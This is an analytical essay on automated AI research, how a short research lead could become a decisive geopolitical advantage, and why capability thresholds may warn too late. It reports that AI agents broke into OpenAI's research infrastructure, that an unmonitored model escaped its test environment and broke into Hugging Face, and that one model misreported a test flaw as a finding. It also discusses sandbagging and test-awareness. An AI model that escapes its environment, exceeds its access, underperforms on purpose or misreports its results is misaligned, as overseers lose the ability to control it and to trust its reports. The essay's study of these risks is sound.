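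A second experiment, in April 2026, gave the agents more freedom. Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

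The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two people, assuming an ordinary working week. The winning method also failed to transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. This is one piece of evidence against the idea that automated researchers could get around a chip shortage by running small experiments in place of large ones.

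PostTrainBench, a public benchmark, tests how much an AI system can improve a small, freely available language model in ten hours on a single chip. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 468* that scores rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% by August, against a human baseline of 51.1%. Locus, a research system from the start-up Intology, set the August record using Claude Opus 5, which scored 34.1% without Locus's additional software. On a version of the benchmark without the usual limit, Locus used more than 4,000 hours of chip time and did better than the small model's official human-tuned release. Clark expected some system to pass the human baseline on the standard benchmark before the end of 2026.

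### Choosing what to try

Evidence about research judgement is thinner, and much of it is less favourable to AI. Anthropic picked out 129 moments in Claude Code sessions from early 2026 when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem had taken a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, had the better idea 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time in April 2026.

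Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was making a mistake, so 64% is less impressive than it sounds. When it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been a strong one, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Together, the two results imply that a model would choose better than its researcher more than half the time only if the researcher was making a mistake at about two thirds of all such moments, and no competent researcher is wrong that often. But the models have been improving at the harder half of the job, noticing that an approach has gone wrong, and a researcher who asked for a second opinion at the right time could already benefit.

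In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), based mainly at Princeton University, tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables of data can detect that the data have changed. The team gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, chips for experiments and internet access. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

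The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Nearly all of the collaborators who made predictions beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The papers failed because the agents made poor research choices. The agent working on personas planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting changed data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method could work, which one of its reviewers called "a huge leap".

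The agents also reviewed their own drafts, and in about fifteen rounds they never recommended acceptance. They often raised the same objections as the human experts did later. In response, they added caveats and narrowed their claims but hardly ever changed the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their credit unspent. On this evidence, agents could often recognise a bad result, which is part of what unattended research needs, but could not work out what to do about it.

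The sample was only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but by November both models were behind the best ones. The team acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the work at a leading company is open-ended in this sense. If Anthropic is right that most progress comes from scaling something up and fixing what breaks, the loop could run mostly without the kind of research the agents failed at.

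Epoch AI has tried newer models on its own work. In a first round in October, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results against Epoch's standards for its employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have sent every one of those pieces of work back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs produced nothing, then presented this as a key finding about the models.

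*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt.

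Epoch studies AI and does not build frontier models, so its tasks are only loosely related to the ones AI would need to do to develop its own successors. The group also removes tasks from its test once AI masters them, so the test will tend to show AI failing at whatever is left. Epoch dropped a chart-making task from the October round, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first try.

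Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, so the success rates from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both rely on AI judges, call for some caution. OpenAI reduces the risk by counting only tasks whose outcome its classifier can establish. In Anthropic's test of next steps, the judge sided with the person about 80% of the time when the person's move was strong, so it at least did not always favour Claude.

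### What AI researchers expected

In August and September 2025, before most of these measurements existed, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers about what they thought would happen (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). They had invited 182 people, and each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

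Seventeen of the 25 interviewees described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles on its own. Events since then fit the first two steps well. The interviewees disagreed about what would follow. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did, perhaps because they had seen unpublished results, or because people who expect an explosion are more likely to join the companies trying to bring one about. The groups were small, with eleven current or former company researchers and nine academics, so the difference may also partly reflect who agreed to talk.

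Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. That proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through personal recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers. They also used Claude to sort answers to some questions into categories, with an option to mark a position as unclear.

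The participants were split over whether governments should set red lines, but almost all favoured measures to make companies more open about their work. They were thinking of regulation, so the interviews don't show what they would think of one state threatening another. Openness would still help with both regulation and deterrence, particularly since 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the systems best at coding and research increasingly to themselves. One professor thought that people would eventually slow the process down and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

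### What people still did, and what would show that the loop had closed

OpenAI classified its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing it, building it, running it, analysing the results and communicating them. Agents did more of every kind of work in August 2026 than in January. At the start of the year they mostly wrote research code, but by August they were doing much more technical help and monitoring of runs. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments because so few people came. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the agents' output.

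People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In the summer they stopped some training after agents broke into the company's research infrastructure. In August they put further restrictions on work with the new Astra models, and the computing allocated to experiments with those models fell by 59% in a week. Experiments with other models took up about 85% of the freed computing, so restricting one line of research did little to reduce the total used for experiments.

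People at Anthropic still choose the problems, decide whether to believe a result, and recognise when to give up on an approach. OpenAI points out that as other tasks are automated, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort. AI could therefore succeed at close to 100% of the tasks delegated to it while the pace of research depended almost entirely on the tasks people still do themselves.

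None of these measures tracks whether AI systems are making better AI researchers. Mythos Preview is far better than Claude Opus 4 at speeding up code, but people, chips and data all contributed to the improvement, and Anthropic's figures do not separate out Claude's contribution. Kirgis and colleagues mention a closer case, in which OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. But there a stronger model helped to finish a weaker one, not a better AI researcher, and OpenAI's 81-page document about the models does not mention the episode. Other groups have built coding agents that rewrite their own code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, but some parts of that system's search process stay fixed.

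To show that the loop had closed, a company would have to let its agents design and train a successor with no research contribution from people, and then find that the successor did the same job better or faster than the agents had. It would need to see this over several generations, because a first success would be as consistent with a loop about to hit diminishing returns as with one that was speeding up.

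## How a modest research lead could become a decisive advantage

One country might automate AI research only a few months before its nearest rival. How worried the rival should be depends on how much progress the leader can make in those months and what it can do with its advantage before the rival catches up.

### Six months that become five years

Suppose the rival trails by L months when the leader automates its research, and automation makes that research m times as fast as it was when people did it. (The size of m depends on the returns to research and the supply of chips for experiments.) The rival continues at the ordinary pace for L months before it can automate too. In that time, the leader makes m × L months of ordinary progress. If L is 6 and m is 10, the leader is 60 months, or five years, of ordinary progress ahead when the rival automates its own research.

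| Calendar lead | Gap if research runs 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 30 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2.5 years |
| 3 months | 9 months | 2.5 years | 7.5 years |
| 6 months | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| 12 months | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |

From then on, research in both countries runs ten times as fast. The rival still reaches each milestone six months after the leader, but the leader now makes far more progress in that time. Similarly, two cars that leave a town a minute apart are 500 metres apart at 30 km/h and two kilometres apart at 120 km/h, though at either speed the second passes every signpost a minute after the first.

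The leader's advantage shrinks again when progress slows. Suppose AI research levels off after ten years' worth of ordinary progress, which the leader completes in month 12 and the rival in month 18. The gap stays at five years' worth of progress from month 6 to month 12, then shrinks to nothing over the next six months. Because the rival is six months behind, the gap always equals the progress the leader has made in the past six months, so it can be large only while the leader is moving fast or has just stopped.

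A "five-year" gap would be smaller than the difference between today's models and those of five years ago, because the multiplier applies to software. AI has improved over the past five years partly because companies kept buying more chips, and a recursion on a fixed stock of chips would not reproduce that part of the improvement.

The same gap could open while humans still do some of the research. A country with a one-year lead whose AI-assisted research ran five times as fast would open a five-year gap, as would a country with a six-month lead and a recursion that sped up research tenfold. Even a modest speed-up matters to a state that is already far behind. If Russia trailed by three years and the leader doubled its pace, the leader would be six years ahead by the time Russia reached the point where the speed-up began. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American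 AI projects, since it cannot otherwise compete. Russia might have that reason long before anyone started a recursion.

### Large is not the same as lasting

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that a recursion could outpace rivals without being explosive, and the arithmetic supports them. With a steady tenfold speedup, six months of research would produce as much progress as five years at the original pace.

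*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, a 2019 essay by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, makes a related argument. When technology advances faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger technological lead, so one project might gain a decisive advantage even if AI took years to go from human ability to far beyond it. This weakens Bostrom's inference that a long takeoff would leave the runner-up close behind. But a long takeoff also gives the runner-up more time to copy and steal, so Kokotajlo's argument works only if the leader can keep its secrets for years.

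Hendrycks and Khoja quote a stronger claim by Amodei, who wrote that because AI can help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Faster research alone would make the advantage large but not durable. It would last only if the leader had more chips than the rival, could hold the rival back, or could take a step within the available months that the rival could not undo.

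A research lead may be too short for the leader to build what its AI designs before the rival's AI catches up. Suppose that in month 6 the leader's AI systems become good enough to design a missile defence that would stop the rival's nuclear weapons, but testing and building it takes two years. The rival's AI systems reach the same standard in month 12. By the time the defence is ready in month 30, the rival has had 18 months to look for a way around it, using AI as good as the AI that designed it. The leader would still have a defence six months before the rival could build its own, and might still have better AI, but the rival would have known about the threat in advance.

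If the weapon is a cyberattack that takes two months to prepare, it is ready in month 8, four months before the rival has AI as capable as the AI that produced it. The leader's best chance of dominating its rivals is therefore to use its AI advantage either to gain power over them within the calendar lead or to stop them from catching up.

A state that has the weapon in time may still not gain a decisive advantage. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. It had few bombs for much of that period and no wish to start another war. A recursion might leave the leading state much less time to decide whether to stop a rival from catching up.

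### From better AI to power over a rival

In *The Race to What?*, a criticism of the idea of an AI race, Bauschard (2026) asks, "How does a marginal advantage on a frontier model become military domination?" Bauschard objects that talk of a race pushes manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics into the background. Five years of progress is more than a marginal advantage, but the question still applies because a recursion speeds up some steps between an idea and a working weapon much more than others.

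| Work | What better software could speed up | What would still take factories, field work or time |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Finding flaws, writing attack code, running many intrusions at once | Reaching systems that have no connection to a network |
| Weapons design | Theory, simulation, choosing among designs | Measuring materials and learning about the rival's actual forces |
| Testing | Planning trials, interpreting results, replacing some trials with simulation | Building prototypes and trying them out |
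| Manufacturing | Designing tools, planning production, finding faults | Building plants, obtaining materials and power, making weapons in quantity |

Cyber operations offer the quickest route because the weapon is software. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the operators of power grids and water systems often leave flaws unrepaired for years, sometimes because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. They describe an attack that switches digital thermostats on and off every few minutes. This could cause power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. They have terrorists in mind, but a state could do the same, and in this case the slowness of physical work would help the attacker. An attack that took weeks to prepare could do damage that lasted longer than the state's research lead.

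Most other weapons need more than a good design. During the Second World War, American scientists were so sure of their uranium bomb's design that they never tested it before the bomb was dropped on Hiroshima. But enriching enough uranium for it took vast industrial plants and years of work. Thousands of brilliant AI physicists could have shortened the design work and might have found a better way to enrich uranium, but someone would still have had to build the plants.

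Simulation can replace some testing, but it is least able to do so for new kinds of weapons, where a state with a research lead would need it most. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992, its laboratories used computer models and data from more than a thousand earlier explosions to check that old warheads still worked. A new kind of weapon would have no such record, and it might have to work the first time against an enemy trying to defeat it.

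Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI*, cite research by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI progress is rather unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. If military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones, then slow progress in robotics would limit how fast the leading country could produce them, because factories would still have to build whatever drones it designed in software. Burdette et al. (2026) at RAND, in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, advise the American military to use AI in ways that take advantage of mass as well as deception and cyber resilience.

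Armed forces must also learn to use what they receive. Another RAND paper, *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, describes the AI race as a marathon to spread AI widely rather than a sprint to the first artificial general intelligence. If military power comes mostly from widespread use, a six-month research lead will matter little.

Hendrycks and Khoja partly answer this. They think being able to develop and field a series of breakthroughs faster than anyone else matters more than any particular superweapon. Instead of relying on a single missile defence, a leader could ask its AI systems to search a long list of possible weapons for one that existing factories can make or that needs no factory. This makes it more plausible that a research lead could quickly become a decisive advantage. Nobody can rule out a cheap and devastating weapon that people have not thought of, but the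 argument then depends on a weapon that no one can describe.

### The nuclear obstacle

How much advantage the leader must gain from its research lead depends on what it wants to achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stays intact, from a strategic monopoly, which also overturns the nuclear balance. Only a strategic monopoly would let a state impose its will on every rival.

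They place the sudden, all-destroying cyberweapon in the first category, along with electromagnetic pulse devices and next-generation drones. As threats to the nuclear balance, they mention a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, the ability to find every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that blocks retaliation. Most of these would probably require many new sensors or interceptors. Finding the launchers may be an exception, because better software could extract more information from the satellites a country already has. On the whole, though, the weapon that a recursion could deliver soonest is the cyberweapon, which they do not expect to produce a strategic monopoly.

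Other analysts doubt that even superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. Delaney notes that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off any network, out of reach of hackers. Even if swarms of tiny drones could jam missile launchers with small explosions, they would be unlikely to disable every launcher, and dozens of warheads might survive for retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon, cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or intercept every missile.

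Rendall and colleagues also warn that speculating about this may be like gorillas wondering how people could defeat them. The warning is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who is confident that superintelligence *could* overcome nuclear weapons. The arithmetic gives a sense of scale. A five-year gap in AI research is much smaller than the gap between people and gorillas, or between the Spanish conquistadors and the Aztecs. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors, and its rivals to the Aztecs. That comparison may suit a recursion that runs for a long time without levelling off, but it is much less convincing for one that stops early.

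*Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues for deterrence, acknowledges that a successful recursion may not produce a decisive advantage. In one outcome it sketches, an American project outpaces China, avoids sabotage and keeps control of its recursion, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. Global power shifts little, and Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

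### Holding the rival back

The leader could try to postpone the deadline instead of racing against it. Delaney describes a country with a large enough lead in AI using that lead to interfere with its adversaries' AI development while it builds up an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage. In the missile defence example, the leader would have to delay the rival by about 18 months to finish before the rival's AI reached the same standard.

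This may be the most plausible route to a decisive advantage, because it begins with software and leaves the slow industrial work for later. The leader could use against its rivals the methods that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends for stopping a leader, such as quietly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the results of training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, so a rival whose new model disappointed might blame its own engineers rather than suspect sabotage.

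Once the rival noticed, it could respond. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that America's threat to answer severe cyberattacks with nuclear weapons would make it very risky for China to sabotage an American project. A leader that sabotaged China's projects would run a similar risk. However good the leader was at cyberwarfare, its data centres would also remain vulnerable until it had built a missile defence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles.

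Governments can also act in advance to make a rival's research lead harder to convert into power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) urges the United States to make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter fast-changing military uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If a country that was behind followed the same advice by repairing its infrastructure software and protecting its nuclear command systems, the leader would need more time to turn its advantage into power. These measures would reduce the danger of a rival's recursion even if no one detected it.

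### Whether the lead would leak away

All this assumes that the rival trails by a fixed number of months and has to do its own research. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the first country to build superintelligence would pull so far ahead. They write that AI advanced at a "digestible pace" from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States. A large lead may never develop if AI doesn't advance in a sudden jump.

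A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* below their article gave the same reply as Hendrycks and Khoja, that a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability if development speeds up. This is correct, and it answers the simplest form of the objection. But a close race still supports the critics' case more than the reply suggests, because a shorter lead in time reduces both the capability gap and the time available to exploit it. With a one-month lead and a tenfold speed-up, the leader gets ahead by ten months of progress at the old pace and has one month to use that advantage.

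It is also unclear how big a gap the leader needs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development as a series of numbered levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that some level lets the country that reaches it dominate every rival below it, even one just a level behind. But a country at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If domination requires a five-year gap, a country with a one-month lead would have to speed up its research 60-fold.

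Theft could close even a large gap immediately. A finished model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model today if it wanted to. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at the second or third of five levels of security. Only the fifth would reliably keep out a well-resourced state, and the companies are very unlikely to reach the fourth or fifth within a few months, which could be most of the lead in calendar time.

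A single theft during a tenfold recursion would soon lose its value, because the leader would make ten months of ordinary progress every month. Regular theft would be much more damaging. If the rival could get past the leader's security every three months, copy the newest model and put it to work at once, the leader could never be more than two and a half years of ordinary progress ahead, however large its original lead and however weak the rival's own research.

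The leader might use its AI systems to prevent theft, though nobody knows whether AI will help defenders more than attackers. If it succeeded, rivals would lose a relatively peaceful way of keeping up, so a recursion would threaten them more. The commenter says theft is arguably a form of sabotage under MAIM, since it narrows the gap between states. Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should not want companies to reach the highest level of security, because weaker security lets rivals see what companies are doing and makes cyberattacks more effective. Weaker security would also make the lead less dangerous.

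Imitation is slower than theft but harder to prevent. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, argue that more computing and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A rival that can buy access to a leading model can also train its own model on the answers (distillation). Diminishing returns and distillation have probably helped keep the present race close. A recursion could make both less useful to rivals if the leader kept its best models and methods to itself, though a rival can learn something merely from seeing that a method or product is possible.

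Some people who fear recursive self-improvement in AI want to spread ideas deliberately. In *AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, Kokotajlo and four co-authors propose that the world delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. If rivals can use each discovery as soon as the leader does, the leader has almost no head start in ideas for faster research to widen. The plan also relies on the threat that each side could destroy the other's computing power, so openness is only part of its protection.

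### Unequal supplies of chips

A country that stole every model and idea would still need chips to run them. Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it from competing with the United States even if it had the same models.

In a recursion, chips run both the AI researchers and their experiments. Suppose the rival has a tenth of the leader's chips, and doubling research input makes progress about 1.5 times as fast (a λ of 0.6 in the growth equation). The rival's research then runs at about a quarter of the leader's speed. If the leader moves at ten times the ordinary pace, it makes five years' worth of progress in its first six months. The rival moves at about two and a half times the ordinary pace, so it needs about 24 months to make the same progress. Since the rival also starts six months later, it finishes about two years after the leader. The leader's calendar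 lead has grown from six months to two years, which is just enough time to test and build the missile defence in the example.

This objection is the only one that strengthens the proponents' case, at least when the leader is American. Wildeford and Delaney's six-month figure measures the gap between the two countries' models while people did the research. If automated research depends more on chips than human research does, that gap could widen even if neither country gained an advantage in ideas. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes a tenfold difference in chips, and a Chinese project might also use chips abroad.

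The result is very different if China starts first. Suppose it begins a recursion six months before the United States, and its research runs at two and a half times the ordinary pace. By the time the Americans start, China is 15 months of ordinary progress ahead. American research then runs at ten times the ordinary pace and catches up in two months. On these figures, Beijing has much more reason to fear an American recursion than Washington has to fear a Chinese one. A trigger adopted by both governments would keep the United States from dominating China, but China probably could not dominate the United States even without it. Washington's interest in such an arrangement would rest more on the risk of a Chinese project losing control of its AI.

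### An uncertainty that strategists have not resolved

Clark (2026) summarised a RAND paper, *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*, in *Import AI 473*. The paper lists whether a decisive advantage is possible as one of five main uncertainties that should shape American policy. As Clark describes it, a unilateral strategy may be sensible if such an advantage is achievable and the United States judges that it can stay dominant. If AI spreads too easily, or something else prevents one country from getting far ahead, nobody will be able to use AI to dictate terms to the world. RAND recommends spending money now to keep both possibilities open.

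Another of the five uncertainties, closely connected to the first, is whether governments can suppress AI programmes, their rivals' or their own. If a state can easily disrupt a foreign AI project, a leader can hold its rivals back long enough to make its advantage decisive, but the rivals can also stop the leader. If disruption is difficult, the leader's project is safe, but so are its rivals' projects, and the calendar lead stays short. The most plausible route to dominance and the proposed means of preventing it therefore both depend largely on how easily states can disrupt AI projects. One side could disrupt the other without being equally vulnerable only if better AI made it much better at attack or defence, which is possible after five years' worth of progress in six months.

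Andrew Lohn is more sceptical in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* (2026), a separate CSET report. He argues that a country leading in AI still needs a specific competitive advantage from it and a plan for turning that advantage into victory despite its adversary's efforts. He expects AI to be decisive in only a few applications, because of bottlenecks outside AI and opponents' countermeasures. The country's superiority in AI may also be "too small and fleeting". Recursive self-improvement could make that superiority much larger, but no less fleeting if the rival is six months behind and has enough chips.

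Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a state can have a decisive advantage only if it stays in control of its AI. A recursion makes losing control more likely because development moves faster and less cautiously. This lowers the chance that any government would dominate the others, but a rival would still have reason to worry, since it could lose its independence to the AI instead.

The rival must decide whether to act before anyone knows how long the lead would take to become a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think states might risk nuclear war to prevent such an advantage, especially if the other side's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. They also think policymakers may dismiss the subject as science fiction. A government that takes it seriously might act on even a modest probability of a decisive advantage, because the loss could be permanent. But if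 a modest probability is enough, a long lead in time or a large imbalance in chips could also be grounds for acting, even while people still do much of the research.

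## Why proponents say capability thresholds warn too late

The fourth premise of the deterrence argument is that tests of a rival's models would warn a government of the rival's recursion too late. AI companies already run such tests and have published policies on how they will respond to the results. Hendrycks and Khoja say little in support of the premise, but the companies' experience in 2025 and 2026 offers several reasons to believe it.

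### From a test to a response

A developer applying a capability threshold first trains a model, then tries to get the best performance out of it, which researchers call elicitation. A model given one attempt and no tools may fail at a task it could do with ten attempts and a web browser. The developer then runs its tests, compares the results with a level it chose beforehand, and takes the measures it promised if the model has reached that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation, a testing timetable and conditions for halting development among the features that companies' policies share.

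Elicitation is easy to get wrong. In a log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or picking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk that it had badly underestimated its models was low.

The companies' thresholds for AI research are much more specific than "AGI". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives two ways to reach its threshold. Anthropic's models could become good enough to "fully substitute" for all the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could reach twice the fastest pace it had sustained without much help from AI, plausibly because of automated research, and look likely to accelerate further. The second condition requires progress itself to double, so making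 researchers twice as productive might not be enough. If the effective scale of models normally grows ninefold in a year, with three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, it would have to grow 81-fold.

According to Anthropic's policy, fast progress in fields such as weapons, robotics and AI itself could cause "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power". Advocates of deterrence fear this same danger, but Anthropic's threshold governs only what Anthropic does.

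OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 and said in August 2026 that it would revise it. The framework's highest risk level, Critical, has two conditions for AI that improves itself. As quoted in the critique *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, one is "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is completing a generation of improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, likewise had one level for AI that has greatly sped up AI development and another for AI that could do the work of a whole research team.

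All three companies therefore define their thresholds by both an ability and a speed. The responses they promise are internal and fairly easy to reverse. OpenAI promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them. Anthropic publishes recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if others don't. A government that used the same thresholds to decide on sabotage would attach a far more serious response to them.

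### What delays the warning

Nobody can test a model before it exists, and interpreting the results takes time. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattack. It confirmed this 25 days later in *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that fell short of stricter security rules as soon as the first results came in, without waiting for the confirmation. A company can act on a suspicion because it loses only some time and money if it is wrong. A government considering an attack on another country's data centres needs to be more certain, so the 25 days would matter more to it than to OpenAI.

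A developer may also skip precautions that it does not expect to need. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

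Even after the break-in, experts disagreed about whether the model had crossed OpenAI's threshold. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Wildeford said that if it had not, OpenAI needed to explain much better how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more serious flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. These experts were discussing a published rule and a known incident, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with less information and perhaps in a hurry.

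Outsiders usually learn about a model later than its developer does. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published charts that included three unreleased models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic makes a rare disclosure of its loss curve and reveals three generations of powerful internal models"). A rival judging Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it. The gap between internal and public models could grow, since 17 of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025 expected developers to increasingly reserve their most advanced systems for internal use.

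Anthropic must publish an analysis of an internal model only if it determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks, from automated research or from AI acting against its developers' wishes, than the models it has already analysed. It then has 30 days to publish. In a recursion running at ten times the ordinary pace, 30 days would be enough for ten months of progress. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but covers internal ones only in some cases.

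A model can also become more capable after a test. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then have it practise tasks and reward it for success (reinforcement learning). In November Pachocki proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Kaplan (2026) objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this leaves out everything a model learns during reinforcement learning.

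Two models that OpenAI released in early 2025 show that a lower pretraining loss does not always mean a more capable model. GPT-4.5 had a lower, and therefore better, loss than o3. But 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") reports that it scored 137 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Software added to a finished model can also improve its performance, as Locus did for Claude Opus 5 on PostTrainBench in August 2026. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) points out that developers cannot entirely foresee such gains when they test a model early.

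A test also becomes less useful once a model gets nearly everything right, because it can't distinguish a model that has just reached the threshold from one that is far beyond it. People then have to rely on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold it used at the time, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it added that confidently ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which its policy strictly required only for models above the threshold.

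Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Pachocki expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" in the next generation (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If a model does badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, its score will understate its capability.

The developer might want a low score too. Kaplan warns that companies could alter their training in ways that worsen the loss without making the model weaker. They would give up almost nothing by doing this, and they would have a much stronger motive to do it if a high score could bring an attack. Independent testers would make cheating harder, but according to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only risk category OpenAI tracks that no outside group evaluated for GPT-5.5.

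Finally, models are much better at some things than others, so no single score marks the point of danger. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks but performed very differently on Epoch's own work. Likewise, a poor memory could keep a model's general intelligence score low long after the model had become excellent at designing its successor.

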